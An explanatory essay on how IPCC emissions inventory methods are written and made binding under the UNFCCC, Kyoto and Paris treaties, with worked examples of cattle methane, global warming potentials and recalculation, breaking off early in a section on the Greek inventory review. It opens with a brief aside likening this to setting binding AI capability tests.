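# How IPCC emissions guidelines became treaty measurement rules, and whether AI capability tests could be set the same way

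## How a national emissions inventory is made, and who decides the method

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly account of the gases that human activity on its territory adds to the atmosphere and removes from it. Countries submit these inventories under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 and the two treaties that grew out of it, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nobody can meter every exhaust pipe, cow and landfill, so the figures are estimates that depend on the method used. Experts working under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an organisation of governments that assesses climate science, write *methodology reports* on how to estimate emissions and removals. The parties to each treaty, meeting as its *treaty body*, then decide whether countries have to use these reports.

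Some rules for AI also depend on measurement. A duty may begin once a model reaches a given level of skill on a test, so someone has to write the test and make it binding. Under the climate treaties, writing the measurement methods and making them binding have long been the jobs of different bodies.

### The calculation

Much of an inventory comes down to one multiplication, which Rypdal, Paciornik and colleagues (2006), in *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines*, give as:

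Emissions = activity data × emission factor

*Activity data* record how much of an activity took place, such as the tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle kept. The *emission factor* is the amount of gas each unit of activity releases.

Cattle, for example, emit methane because microbes in their rumens produce it while breaking down feed. To estimate these emissions, the inventory compiler (the person or office that puts the inventory together) needs a headcount and a figure for the methane per head. The livestock chapter of the 2006 Guidelines, IPCC (2006), gives default figures by region, such as 60 kg per head a year for non-dairy cattle in Oceania.

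*Illustration: methane from an invented herd of 2 million cattle*

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Methane emitted | 2,000,000 head × 60 kg | 120,000 tonnes of methane |
| Conversion to carbon dioxide | 120,000 tonnes × 28 | 3.36 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent |

The 28 is methane's *global warming potential* (GWP), the factor that converts a tonne of a gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over a chosen period, here a hundred years. It comes from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. The Fourth used 25, which would put emissions from the same animals at 3.0 million tonnes. Scientists publish these values, but the parties to the treaty choose which report and period to use. A 2011 treaty decision, reproduced in the IPCC secretariat's collection *Matters Related to UNFCCC and Other International Bodies* (2013), required the Fourth Assessment Report's hundred-year values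 from 2015 onwards.

The choice of emission factor can change the result much more. With the default for Africa and the Middle East, 31 kg per animal, the invented herd emits 62,000 tonnes of methane, about half as much. The regional defaults for cattle range from 27 kg for non-dairy animals on the Indian subcontinent to 128 kg for dairy cows in North America.

Simple multiplication does not work for some sources. Waste in a landfill gives off methane for years after it is buried, so compilers use a decay function. For forests, they can calculate the difference in the carbon held in the trees between two dates. They then add up the sub-categories within energy, industry, land use (including farming) and waste to get the national total.

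Calculating a national total also requires conventions that cannot be derived from measurement. Petrol bought in one country and burned in another is counted in the country of sale, because statistics on fuel sales are better than statistics on driving. Countries report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately from their national totals. They count emissions from farmed deer but not wild deer. When a power station burns wood, they record the carbon dioxide under land use, as a loss of carbon from the forest, and enter zero under energy to avoid counting it twice. These rules are sensible, but they also determine which country each tonne is assigned to, which helps explain why governments want a say in the method.

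### How much detail a country owes

A poor country with a small statistical office cannot do as much work on its inventory as a rich country with a large dairy industry, so the 2006 Guidelines offer *tiers*, usually three levels of method for each source. According to the brochure the IPCC issued with them, this lets well-resourced compilers use sophisticated methods while those with less money or experience can still produce comparable results.

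Tier 1 is the calculation above, with a default factor and readily available statistics. At Tier 2 a country works out its own factor from what its animals eat. The livestock chapter uses this equation:

EF = GE × (Ym / 100) × 365 / 55.65

GE is the energy in the animal's daily feed, Ym is the percentage of that energy that turns into methane, and 55.65 is the energy in a kilogram of methane, with both energies in megajoules. An animal that eats 141 megajoules a day and turns 6.5% of it into methane, the usual value for grazing cattle, emits 60 kg of methane a year. If the same intake comes almost entirely from grain and other concentrates, the chapter's conversion rate drops to 3% and the emission factor to 28 kg. Tier 3 uses detailed models of diet, digestion and season, often supported by direct measurements.

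Under Tier 1, the emission factor stays the same from year to year, so estimated emissions change only with the number of animals. The estimate misses the effect of bigger cows that eat more, or of a feed additive that suppresses methane. The IPCC therefore directs countries that want to capture such trends to use Tier 2. IPCC (2019), the revised livestock chapter, adds an intermediate method, Tier 1a, with separate default factors for high- and low-productivity herds.

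A higher tier also does not guarantee a more accurate estimate. According to the 2006 chapter, a Tier 3 model that uses unreliable data can do worse than Tier 1, and such models should undergo wide international peer review. The problem is usually the data. Few countries know how digestible the feed is in each region, and a 10% error in average digestibility produces a 12 to 20% error in the methane estimate.

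Compilers focus their effort on *key categories*, the sources and sinks that contribute most to the national total, its trend or its uncertainty. The most common procedure is to rank categories by size and mark the largest as key until together they cover 95% of the total. Countries should normally use Tier 2 or 3 for these categories, unless the cost is prohibitive. Within a livestock category, the livestock chapter's rule of thumb is to use the better method for any species, such as cattle or sheep, that accounts for 25 to 30% or more of the category's emissions.

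Every estimate needs a statement of uncertainty. The IPCC puts the error in a Tier 1 factor for livestock at 30 to 50% either way, and in a Tier 2 factor at about 20%. It expects a country to know its headcount to within 20%. Independent errors in a product combine, roughly, as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the invented herd, with a factor uncertain by 30% and a headcount uncertain by 20%, the combined uncertainty is √(0.30² + 0.20²), or 36%, which puts emissions between 77,000 and 163,000 tonnes of methane. Moving to Tier 2 reduces the uncertainty only to 28%, because the headcount is still uncertain by 20%. Extra money might therefore be better spent on a livestock census than on rumen research.

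The Guidelines call these demands, taken together, *good practice*. Rypdal and colleagues define a good-practice inventory as one with "neither over- nor under-estimates so far as can be judged", and with uncertainties as small as practicable. This is a standard for the compiler's conduct, so a compiler can meet it and still be some way from the true figure. Good practice comes with five tests of quality: transparency, completeness, consistency over time, comparability between countries, and accuracy. The later update of the Guidelines did not change this framework. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) marks the passages on basic estimation methods and on inventory quality "No refinement".

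Compilers repeat more work to keep the inventory consistent over time than to meet any other requirement. Suppose that the country with 2 million cattle switches to Tier 2, finds that its animals eat 155 megajoules a day, and arrives at 66 kg a head. Its current estimate becomes 132,000 tonnes. If the figure for 1990 stays at 120,000 tonnes, the inventory shows a 10% rise even though the herd has not grown, and a reader cannot tell whether the cattle or the method changed. To make the whole series comparable, the compiler re-estimates the earlier years with the new method, a step called *recalculation*. The new series is flat if the cattle of 1990 ate as much as today's, but some of the rise is real if they ate less. Where the old feed data no longer exist, the Guidelines offer techniques for splicing two series or filling gaps. Recalculation also matters politically, because a better method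 can raise or lower the figure for a year against which a government has already promised a cut.

### How the IPCC writes and accepts a method

The rules for producing a methodology report are in Appendix A to the principles that govern the Panel's work, which IPCC (2013) gives as last amended in Batumi in October 2013. The rules were extended to all methodology reports in the early 2000s. According to IPCC's *Procedures for Approving Methodology Reports* (2003), the Panel asked for the amendments in April 2002, and the draft went to its Paris session in February 2003.

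Proposals for new guidance often come from the UNFCCC. It invited the IPCC to prepare the 2006 Guidelines, and at Durban in 2011 the treaty's parties asked the IPCC to review its guidance on forests and other land and update it if necessary. The IPCC can also act on its own initiative. In either case, its member governments decide in plenary whether to prepare a report.

A scoping meeting comes before that decision. Governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's elected bureaux nominate participants, and the bureau in charge of inventories selects them, considering expertise, region, gender and the mix of experienced and new participants. The meeting drafts an outline. The Panel then agrees the scope, outline, timetable and budget, so governments control what the report will cover before anyone writes a chapter. *Governmental Approval*, a study of the part that states play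 in IPCC reports, treats this stage as a struggle over who controls the narrative. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have opposed references to "fossil fuel". The study finds that authors work autonomously once the outline is approved. Its examples concern the Panel's reports on climate science and policy, but the outline of a methodology report needs the same approval, and a source of emissions missing from that outline has no chapter.

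The bureau picks the authors from lists that governments and observer organisations contribute to, though it may add experts known for their publications. At least one lead author, and normally two or more, should come from a developing country. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature and must set out differing views when each has serious technical support.

The draft then goes through two rounds of review. Experts comment first, normally over eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on the revised draft over at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. The drafts stay confidential until the report is final. The IPCC then publishes them with every comment and the authors' replies, so an outsider can check whether a government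 got the changes it asked for.

The last stage is the plenary session. The IPCC has three grades of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments go through the text. *Approval* means governments agree on the text line by line, and the Panel reserves it for the summaries for policymakers that accompany its scientific assessments. *Adoption* proceeds section by section. *Acceptance* means the plenary endorses a full report as presenting a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject, without line-by-line negotiation. A methodology report opens with an overview chapter on its background and structure instead of a summary for policymakers. The Panel adopts this chapter after a further round of written comments from governments. The other chapters, which contain all the equations and default factors, need only acceptance.

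The lead authors remain responsible for the content of those chapters, which can be changed after acceptance only to make small editorial corrections or to keep them consistent with the overview. The cover must state that the Panel has accepted the report "but not approved in detail". Delegates from well over a hundred governments could hardly negotiate several volumes of emission factors, and Appendix A cites the volume and technical detail as a practical limit on changes in session, but does not ban them outright. A government that objects strongly enough to a passage can therefore still cause difficulties at the end, and these can be considerable because the Panel tries to decide by consensus.

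The Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories (TFI) runs this work day to day. The IPCC created it in 1998 to take over a programme that one of its scientific working groups had run with the OECD and the International Energy Agency. The Task Force brings its reports straight to the Panel, whereas the working groups accept their own reports first. The IPCC says that two elected co-chairs and an elected bureau of twelve manage the programme under the direction of the member governments. They also maintain inventory software and a database of emission factors beyond the printed defaults.

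A small office, the Technical Support Unit, does the daily work from the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies in Hayama, Japan. According to IPCC's *National Greenhouse Gas Inventories Programme*, the Japanese government has funded the unit since 1999. The unit's website lists eight staff for 2026, while people from institutions around the world write the guidelines. The permanent staff behind the world's emissions accounts is therefore very small and depends heavily on one government's support, but the unit has kept the same host and funder for more than 25 years, longer than many scientific programmes do.

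### What the treaties ask for

An accepted report obliges nobody. Its force depends on the treaties, and they do not all use the same formula.

| Treaty | Clause | Wording on methods | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (1992) | Article 4.1(a) | "comparable methodologies to be agreed upon by the Conference of the Parties" | Treaty body |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Article 5.2 | "accepted by" the IPCC "and agreed upon by" the Conference of the Parties at its third session | IPCC and treaty body |
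| Paris Agreement (2015) | Article 13.7(a) | "good practice methodologies accepted by" the IPCC "and agreed upon by" the treaty body | IPCC and treaty body |

Under the Convention, the Conference of the Parties (COP) could choose any comparable method, whoever wrote it, but it has turned to the IPCC from the start. The opening paragraph of the 2006 Guidelines calls the IPCC's earlier methods "internationally agreed", and the footnote to that phrase cites only meetings and decisions under the UNFCCC. The Guidelines evidently treat methods as internationally agreed through the treaty process rather than through acceptance by the Panel.

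The Kyoto Protocol named the IPCC in the rule itself. It required methods that the IPCC had accepted and the COP had agreed upon at one particular session, and it allowed revised methods to count only towards targets for later periods. The Paris Agreement still requires both the IPCC's acceptance and the parties' agreement but does not specify a session, so the parties can agree upon new editions as they appear. It extends the duty to every party, whereas Kyoto's numerical targets applied only to developed countries and those in transition from central planning. The parties later set out the details in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018).

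On the treaty side, technical matters go first to the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). Its formal task is to provide information and advice, but its members are government delegates, who negotiate the wording of draft decisions before sending them up. The COP makes the final decision under the Convention, the CMP under the Kyoto Protocol and the CMA under the Paris Agreement. These are in effect one conference meeting in three capacities, and only the parties to a treaty may make decisions under it. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide matters of substance by consensus, which means that a text passes if nobody formally objects.

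The Durban decision of 2011, as IPCC reproduces it, gives different legal weight to different parts of the 2006 Guidelines. Developed countries "shall" use the methods in the Guidelines, but they "may" use national methods instead if these are scientifically based, well documented and compatible with the Guidelines. For key categories they "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier, and they "shall" explain why if national circumstances prevent it. They "shall" quantify their uncertainties, but are only "encouraged" to refine their estimates for land with Tier 3 methods. Scientists call nearly all of this "good practice", and diplomats decided which parts of it a country may leave undone.

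Whole reports can be sorted the same way. A 2013 decision says that developed countries "shall" use the revised reporting guidelines, which are built on the 2006 Guidelines, but only "encourages" them to use the IPCC's 2013 supplement on wetlands (UNFCCC 2013). The two IPCC reports had the same scientific standing, since the Panel had accepted both, but they differed in legal standing.

So neither body can impose a method alone. If the IPCC accepts a method but the treaty body has not agreed to it, a country may find it useful but breaks no rule by ignoring it. If the treaty body wrote its own emission factors, they would not satisfy the formula of Kyoto or Paris, because the IPCC would not have accepted them. Parties that dislike the available methods can at most withhold agreement, soften "shall" to "encourages", or ask the experts for something else.

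This is only a limited separation of powers, because largely the same governments sit in both bodies. A government that wants to stop a method has two chances to do so. In the Panel, governments receive a finished technical report and have to accept most of it or send it back, whereas in the SBSTA they bargain over a few pages of legal text and can trade concessions on it for concessions on other agenda items.

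### Whether a treaty-body decision is law

Parliaments ratify treaties but not the hundreds of decisions that treaty bodies take afterwards, and neither the Convention nor the Paris Agreement gives its treaty body a general power to legislate. Lawyers have therefore argued for years about what legal force the word "shall" has in such a decision.

Daniel Bodansky's *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) takes the common view that COP decisions do not bind as such, but that a treaty can make them binding. Inventory methods are a fairly clear case. A state that ratified the Paris Agreement accepted a duty to report an inventory made with methods that the parties would agree on. Once they agree, the Agreement itself obliges the state to use those methods. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein's *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000) had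 gone further, regarding treaty bodies as institutions in their own right, somewhat like international organisations, which may hold implied powers as well as express ones. That stronger claim is hardly needed for inventory methods, because the clauses expressly give the parties the power to set them.

A COP decision can also have legal effect through a second route, the interpretation of the treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, concluded in 2018 that a decision of a conference of parties can embody such an agreement if it expresses agreement in substance between the parties. Adoption by consensus alone does not prove this, because a delegation may stay silent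 without sharing the view. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice accepted that a COP decision can create binding obligations where the treaty provides for this, and that it can also count as a later agreement on what the treaty means.

Jutta Brunnée, in *COPing with Consent* (2002), thought that focusing on whether decisions are formally binding misses much of how treaty bodies influence states. These bodies steer what states do through decisions to which the states never gave the formal consent that a treaty requires, and she wanted an account of law-making that could explain why governments still treat such decisions as rules. Her point has some relevance to inventories, since a compiler in an environment ministry who reads "shall" in the reporting guidelines is unlikely to ask whether it binds by delegation or by interpretation.

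The doctrine has limits, though. A decision can settle what a treaty clause leaves open, but it cannot widen the clause, so the parties to the Paris Agreement could not use Article 13.7(a) to prescribe a method that the IPCC had never accepted. And if a decision only "encourages" the use of a method, a country is free not to use it, whatever its scientific merits.

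## The Kyoto Protocol: methods and gas weights fixed for each period

Under the Convention, developed countries used inventories to report their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol also used these inventories to check whether each country had stayed within a legal limit, so a new emission factor could put a country in breach even if its actual emissions had not risen. The negotiators therefore tied each set of targets to methods and gas weights agreed in advance.

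### How an estimate became a limit

The parties adopted the Protocol in December 1997. Its targets covered two *commitment periods*, 2008 to 2012 and 2013 to 2020, according to the short history in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). They applied to the countries in Annex I to the Convention, meaning the developed countries and those leaving central planning. Under Article 3, in the text printed in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), each of these countries had an *assigned amount*, the most it could emit over the first period:

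Assigned amount = base-year emissions × Annex B percentage × 5

The five is the number of years in the period. Annex B to the Protocol (UNFCCC, 1997) sets the percentage at 92 for the European Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and 110 for Iceland. The base year was normally 1990. Some countries leaving central planning used earlier years, from before their heavy industry collapsed. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. Any Annex I country could use 1995 as the base year for three groups of industrial fluorinated gases.

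A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a percentage of 92 could emit 460 million tonnes over five years. Both that total and the emissions counted against it were estimates, since the total came from the base-year inventory and the emissions from the inventories for each of the five years. The difference between them was worth money because countries could sell each other part of their assigned amounts. A country that stayed below its limit could also ask to carry the surplus forward to a later period.

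Article 5 therefore specified how to calculate emissions. Article 5.2 required the COP to agree on the methods at the Kyoto conference. If a country did not use these methods, reviewers could replace its estimate through an *adjustment*. The parties had to review the methods regularly and could revise them, but a revision applied to compliance only for "any commitment period adopted subsequent to that revision". Article 5.3 set the same rule for global warming potentials.

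The cut-off is the date the parties adopt a period, which was 1997 for the first one. A better method agreed in 2001 would have had to wait for the next set of targets, even though the first period was still seven years away. The logic is that a target of 92% is a promise about the result of a particular calculation. A government accepts it after examining its own emission sources under methods it knows and judging what the cut will cost. If the parties could change the method afterwards, they could make the target harder or easier without renegotiating it. The Protocol also allowed no reservations, so a country could not ratify the target and opt out of the methods.

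### The methods of the first period

The COP chose the methods on the day it adopted the Protocol. In decision 2/CP.3 it reaffirmed that parties "should" use the *Revised 1996 Guidelines*, the IPCC's inventory methods of the time. The word "should" was weak on its own, but Article 5.2 of the Protocol used "shall", which made the methods agreed at that session mandatory.

The same short decision also settled several questions that were not matters of chemistry. It left emissions from international transport fuel and from multilateral operations under the United Nations Charter out of national totals, but at least one country had to count the emissions from any other joint operation. Countries were to estimate actual emissions of the fluorinated gases where they had the data. This is harder than counting the quantity of each gas bought by industry, because much of it stays inside refrigerators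 and other equipment for years.

In May 2000, more than two years after the cut-off, the IPCC accepted *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* at its session in Montreal. The draft decision in UNFCCC's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* endorsed the report "as an elaboration of" the Revised 1996 Guidelines. An elaboration fills in a method that the parties have already agreed, so compilers could apply the new guidance in the first period, 2008 to 2012. The guidance could not have counted for that period if the parties had treated it as a revision of the 1996 methods.

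This was a fairly generous reading of Article 5.2, since guidance on choosing methods and handling uncertainty can change an estimate as much as a new factor can. But the parties agreed to it in the treaty body, years before the first period began. They also allowed for later additions in their decision on land use, which is listed in a UNFCCC slide presentation on Kyoto methods and called for the 1996 Guidelines together with "any future elaboration of them". The rule against mid-period revision therefore bound a single government more tightly than it bound the parties acting together.

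When the first period opened in 2008, the IPCC had already published the 2006 Guidelines and two newer sets of global warming potentials. Countries still accounted for their emissions through 2012 with the 1996 methods, as elaborated in 2000, and with gas weights from 1995. This made their accounts somewhat less accurate, but it kept the meaning of their targets the same.

The parties could set new methods and gas weights for the second period. In 2008 the working group negotiating new Kyoto targets left the use of the 2006 Guidelines to later decisions, according to its conclusions, which UNFCCC published. The parties agreed on the Fourth Assessment Report's gas weights in 2011 and adopted the new targets at Doha a year later, in the order Article 5.3 required. They used cross-references to bring the older Kyoto rules into line with the newer methods. Under a draft UNFCCC decision, each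 mention of the 1996 Guidelines and the 2000 guidance was to be read as referring to their successors. The rules were in so many places that the secretariat compiled them in UNFCCC (2017). The Doha Amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended (UNFCCC, 2022).

### When recalculation cancels a revision

Suppose a country is allowed to emit 92 units a year, 8% below a base of 100, and it emits 91. Its compilers then adopt a better emission factor that raises the estimate by 5%, although nothing has changed in the country's power stations or fields.

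*Illustration: one revision, three results*

| | Base year | Limit (92%) | Current year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old factor throughout | 100 | 92 | 91 | Complies |
| New factor for the current year only | 100 | 92 | 95.6 | Breach |
| New factor for both years | 105 | 96.6 | 95.6 | Complies |

If the country applies the new factor only to the current year, it appears to breach its limit only because the calculation changed. If it also applies the factor to the base year, the limit rises along with the emissions estimate, and the country still complies. The same is true of any revision that multiplies both years by the same number k, because the test kE ≤ 0.92 × kB, where E is current emissions and B is base-year emissions, gives the same answer as E ≤ 0.92 × B. Under the reporting guidelines in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), which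 follow this reasoning, developed countries should include the base year whenever they recalculate.

Usually, though, a revision affects one source rather than raising every estimate by the same percentage, and that source's share of the total may have changed since the base year. Suppose cattle made up 20 of the 100 units in the base year and a new factor raises every cattle estimate by 25%. The base-year total becomes 105 and the limit becomes 96.6. Whether a country that now emits 91 units by the old method meets the new limit depends on how many of those units come from cattle.

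*Illustration: a 25% increase in the factor for cattle, base year recalculated*

| Cattle now (old method) | Everything else now | Revised total | Against a limit of 96.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 93.5 | 3.1 below |
| 20 | 71 | 96.0 | 0.6 below |
| 30 | 61 | 98.5 | 1.9 above |

Even in the middle row, where the herd has not changed, the country loses some of its margin, because the revision adds five units to both years but only 92% of the base-year increase is added to the limit. In the bottom row the country is in breach, and this time the breach is real, because the country let a source grow that was larger than the old factor showed. Recalculation removes the part of a revision that is common to both years and leaves the part that reflects what the country did, which is what a compliance test should measure.

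That works only if the compiler can apply the new method to the old year. Where the 1990 data no longer exist, the base-year figure and any limit calculated from it depend partly on an assumption about how to fill the gap.

The Kyoto parties also legally barred recalculation of a country's assigned amount once it was settled. Under the accounting rules that UNFCCC negotiators drafted in 2001, each country had to submit a report establishing its assigned amount by 1 January 2007, or a year after the Protocol entered into force for it if that was later. Expert reviewers checked the report, and once any disputes were resolved, the assigned amount was recorded in a database and was to "remain fixed for the commitment period". The treaty body adopted the rules at its first session, in the decision published in UNFCCC's *Modalities for the accounting of assigned amounts under Article 7, paragraph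 4*.

From then on, compilers could still recalculate 1990 in their annual inventories, but doing so no longer changed the limit. They could also improve their estimates of current emissions, because Article 5.2 fixed the guidelines but not each country's choice of method within them. A country that moved to a more detailed method in 2010 could therefore end up like the second row of the first table, with 95.6 units against a limit of 92.

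A revision in the other direction gave the country a windfall. If the new factor lowered the estimate by 5%, the 91 units became about 86.5 and the surplus grew from 1 unit to 5.5, which the country could sell or carry forward. It made sense for a government to improve its estimates before the initial review, when the changes would still affect both its allowance and the emissions counted against it.

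There were still good reasons to fix the amount. Countries were going to trade parts of it, and if the limit could change, a later recalculation might show that a seller had never had a surplus. Fixing the amount also stopped governments from raising their limit late in the period by revising their 1990 emissions upward. Until the review, they still had an incentive to report high base-year emissions, and the parties knew it. In the UNFCCC's draft decision *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2001), the parties acknowledged that countries must not underestimate their emissions or overestimate those of the base year. They were concerned here only with errors that would help the country under review.

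### What a tonne of methane is worth

The Protocol covers six gases or groups of gases, and a country could meet its target by cutting any of them. This requires an exchange rate between gases, and UNFCCC's *Common metrics* describes global warming potentials in those terms. The hypothetical herd in the previous section emits 120,000 tonnes of methane a year. Its emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent have risen by a third since Kyoto, with no change in the herd, because methane is now assigned a higher global warming potential.

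*Illustration: 120,000 tonnes of methane under three sets of 100-year values*

| IPCC report | GWP of methane | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Assessment (1995) | 21 | 2.52 | First Kyoto period |
| Fourth Assessment (2007) | 25 | 3.00 | Second Kyoto period; developed countries' inventories from 2015 |
| Fifth Assessment (2013) | 28 | 3.36 | Paris Agreement; all countries' Convention reports by the end of 2024 |

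These increases reflect changes in the science, and a treaty body that adopts them is updating a measurement. Scientists cannot settle the time horizon in the same way. UNFCCC's *Information on Global Warming Potentials* (2004) defines a GWP as the radiative effect of one substance relative to another, integrated over a chosen time horizon. As a formula:

GWP = (heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas over H years) / (heat trapped by 1 kg of CO2 over H years)

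Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years in the air, whereas part of any carbon dioxide release remains for many centuries. Lengthening H therefore keeps adding to the carbon dioxide term on the bottom of the fraction but adds almost nothing to the methane term on top. The Fifth Assessment Report gives methane a value of 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100. The herd's emissions are thus equivalent to 10.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 3.36 million over 100, and both figures are correct.

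A 100-year horizon gives equal weight to heat trapped in the first and ninety-ninth years, and no weight to heat trapped after the hundredth. There is no physical reason to stop there. Someone mainly worried about melting ice or heatwaves in the next few decades would choose a shorter period, and someone concerned with the distant future would choose a longer one.

The parties settled on a hundred-year horizon for global warming potentials (GWPs) in stages. At their first conference, in 1995, they decided that countries "may" use GWPs with hundred-year values and could also show at least one other horizon. In 1996 they required any country using GWPs to use the hundred-year values. In Decision 2/CP.3 they kept that horizon for the Kyoto Protocol, allowed others "for information purposes only", and acknowledged that GWP estimates involved "inherent and complicated uncertainties".

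SBSTA returned to the question in 2009, and in 2011 it acknowledged that GWPs were well defined and still useful, but had not been designed for a particular policy goal. It also recognised the limits of the hundred-year GWP for short-lived gases. The Kyoto negotiators expressed the same reservation in UNFCCC (2011), a draft text for the second period. They asked SBSTA to study what a different metric would mean for later periods, but kept the hundred-year GWP for the second period.

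### The case for measuring temperature

The main alternative is the *global temperature potential* (GTP). It compares how much warmer a kilogram of each gas makes the world in a chosen future year. After a hundred years, nearly all the methane has gone and much of the warming it caused has faded, so the Fifth Assessment Report puts its GTP at only 4. By that measure, the herd emits 0.48 million tonnes.

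Supporters point out that governments have stated their goal as a limit on temperature, so a metric that measures temperature fits it better. They also have a point about steady sources, which the hundred-year GWP records as a constant yearly flow whether the gas is methane or carbon dioxide. A herd that stays the same size for decades adds little further warming, because its new methane roughly replaces the old methane that breaks down. A power station with constant emissions keeps adding to the stock of carbon dioxide and so keeps raising the temperature.

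However, the GTP goes one step further along the chain from emissions to damage, from trapped heat to temperature. This adds uncertainty, because scientists have to use a model to estimate how the climate responds and how quickly the ocean takes up heat. The metric also excludes warming before the chosen year, however harmful, and is very sensitive to which year is chosen. For methane, the value is 67 after 20 years and 4 after 100. Using a GTP therefore still requires choosing a time horizon, and the choice matters more. According to the UNFCCC, the choice of metric still depends on which aspects of climate change matter most for the purpose.

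The weight given to each gas can greatly affect compliance. Suppose two countries each start with 70 units of emissions from carbon dioxide and 30 from methane, with methane counted at a global warming potential (GWP) of 21, and each must cut its total by 8%. Country A cuts nine units of carbon dioxide, and country B cuts nine units of methane.

*Illustration: the same cuts under three weights for methane, base year recalculated*

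| Weight of methane | Limit | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (GWP, 1995) | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 28 (GWP, 2013) | 101.2 | 101.0 | 98.0 |
| 4 (GTP, 2013) | 69.7 | 66.7 | 74.0 |

At the Kyoto weight, the two countries have done equally well. With the newer GWP both comply, and country B does better than its target requires. With the GTP country B is in breach, though it has carried out exactly the policy it promised. Recalculating the base year does not help, because the new weight changes how much the cut itself counts. Emission factors can, at least in principle, be right or wrong, but no experiment could show that 28 or 4 is the right weight for a treaty. This is a reason to let governments choose the weight, and to have them do so before they accept their targets.

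Brazil has been the best-known advocate of the temperature approach. In the negotiations before Kyoto, it proposed dividing the developed countries' cuts according to how much each had contributed to the rise in global temperature. Its later inventories have shown totals in GTP beside those in GWP. Brazil also has one of the world's largest cattle herds, so using GTP would greatly reduce the weight given to a major part of its emissions. Other governments therefore have reason to examine its arguments closely, but Brazil's interest doesn't make those arguments wrong, and countries with few cattle and much coal have their own interest in keeping GWP.

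### The rule since Paris

The Paris Agreement has no assigned amounts, and its rule on gas weights has no equivalent of the Kyoto cut-off. Countries "shall" use the hundred-year GWPs from the Fifth Assessment Report, or those from a later report once the CMA agrees on them. They may also report totals in another metric, and UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022) gives the global temperature potential as an example. This allows Brazil's practice, but only as supplementary information.

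In Glasgow in 2021, the parties specified which table in the Fifth Assessment Report countries must use for the gas weights, "excluding the value for fossil methane". The report gives methane from coal, oil and gas a separate weight of 30 because it breaks down into carbon dioxide that was not recently in the air. The parties decided to count it at 28, like methane from cattle. For a gas field that leaks 120,000 tonnes of methane a year, this lowers the total from 3.60 to 3.36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

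Under the Convention, meanwhile, developed countries had reported with a methane value of 25 since 2015, while the 2002 decision for developing countries still gave 21. Identical herds would have been reported as 3.00 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in a developed country and 2.52 million in a developing one. At Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, the COP moved all parties to the Fifth Assessment values by 31 December 2024. A UNFCCC draft still has that date in square brackets, which mark words not yet agreed, along with a phrase that would have tied any future decision to hundred-year GWPs from a later report. The advance text of the decision, UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, keeps the date and drops the phrase. Under the Convention, at least, the parties have therefore not committed to basing the next update on the hundred-year GWP.

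By 2028, they have to consider whether to update the values, together with a review of the Paris reporting rules. The newest values are in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, which gives methane from cattle a value of about 27. Using it would lower the herd's total slightly, to 3.24 million tonnes. The IPCC presented its findings on metrics to SBSTA at a workshop in Bonn in June 2023, but SBSTA had already postponed its discussion until its sixty-sixth session, in 2027.

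There are therefore no formal talks on the subject in 2026. The agenda SBSTA adopted in June, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), has two methodological items, one on a data interface and one on fuel for international transport. The November agenda, on UNFCCC's *SBSTA 65* page, has the same two. SBSTA shelved the separate Kyoto study of metrics in 2016 and will resume it only if the parties begin to consider a third commitment period.

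## Greece and Croatia: what happened when an inventory was challenged

Because the Kyoto Protocol fixed its methods in advance, people from other countries could check a government's figures. A foreign reviewer could not measure what a Greek power station had emitted in 1990, but she could look up which method the inventory's compiler had used, check whether the agreed guidelines allowed it, and recalculate the figure if they didn't. Any dispute was then about whether the government had followed the guidelines, which is a narrower question than whether it was telling the truth.

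### From a query to a ruling

An *expert review team*, drawn from a roster of specialists, checked each country's report. In April 2007, a team of six from Switzerland, Slovenia, Finland, China, Argentina and the Philippines visited Athens to examine Greece's *initial report*, the document that established its assigned amount. They divided the work by sector, including energy, agriculture and waste, and published their findings in the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007).

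The timetable for annual inventories is in UNFCCC's *Technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005), the draft that SBSTA forwarded for what became decision 20/CMP.1. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the review team had to send the country a list of problems, marking those that would need an adjustment. The country then had six weeks to reply and could submit revised estimates. If a problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment in consultation with the country, which then had four weeks to accept or reject it. If the country rejected the adjustment, the dispute went to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

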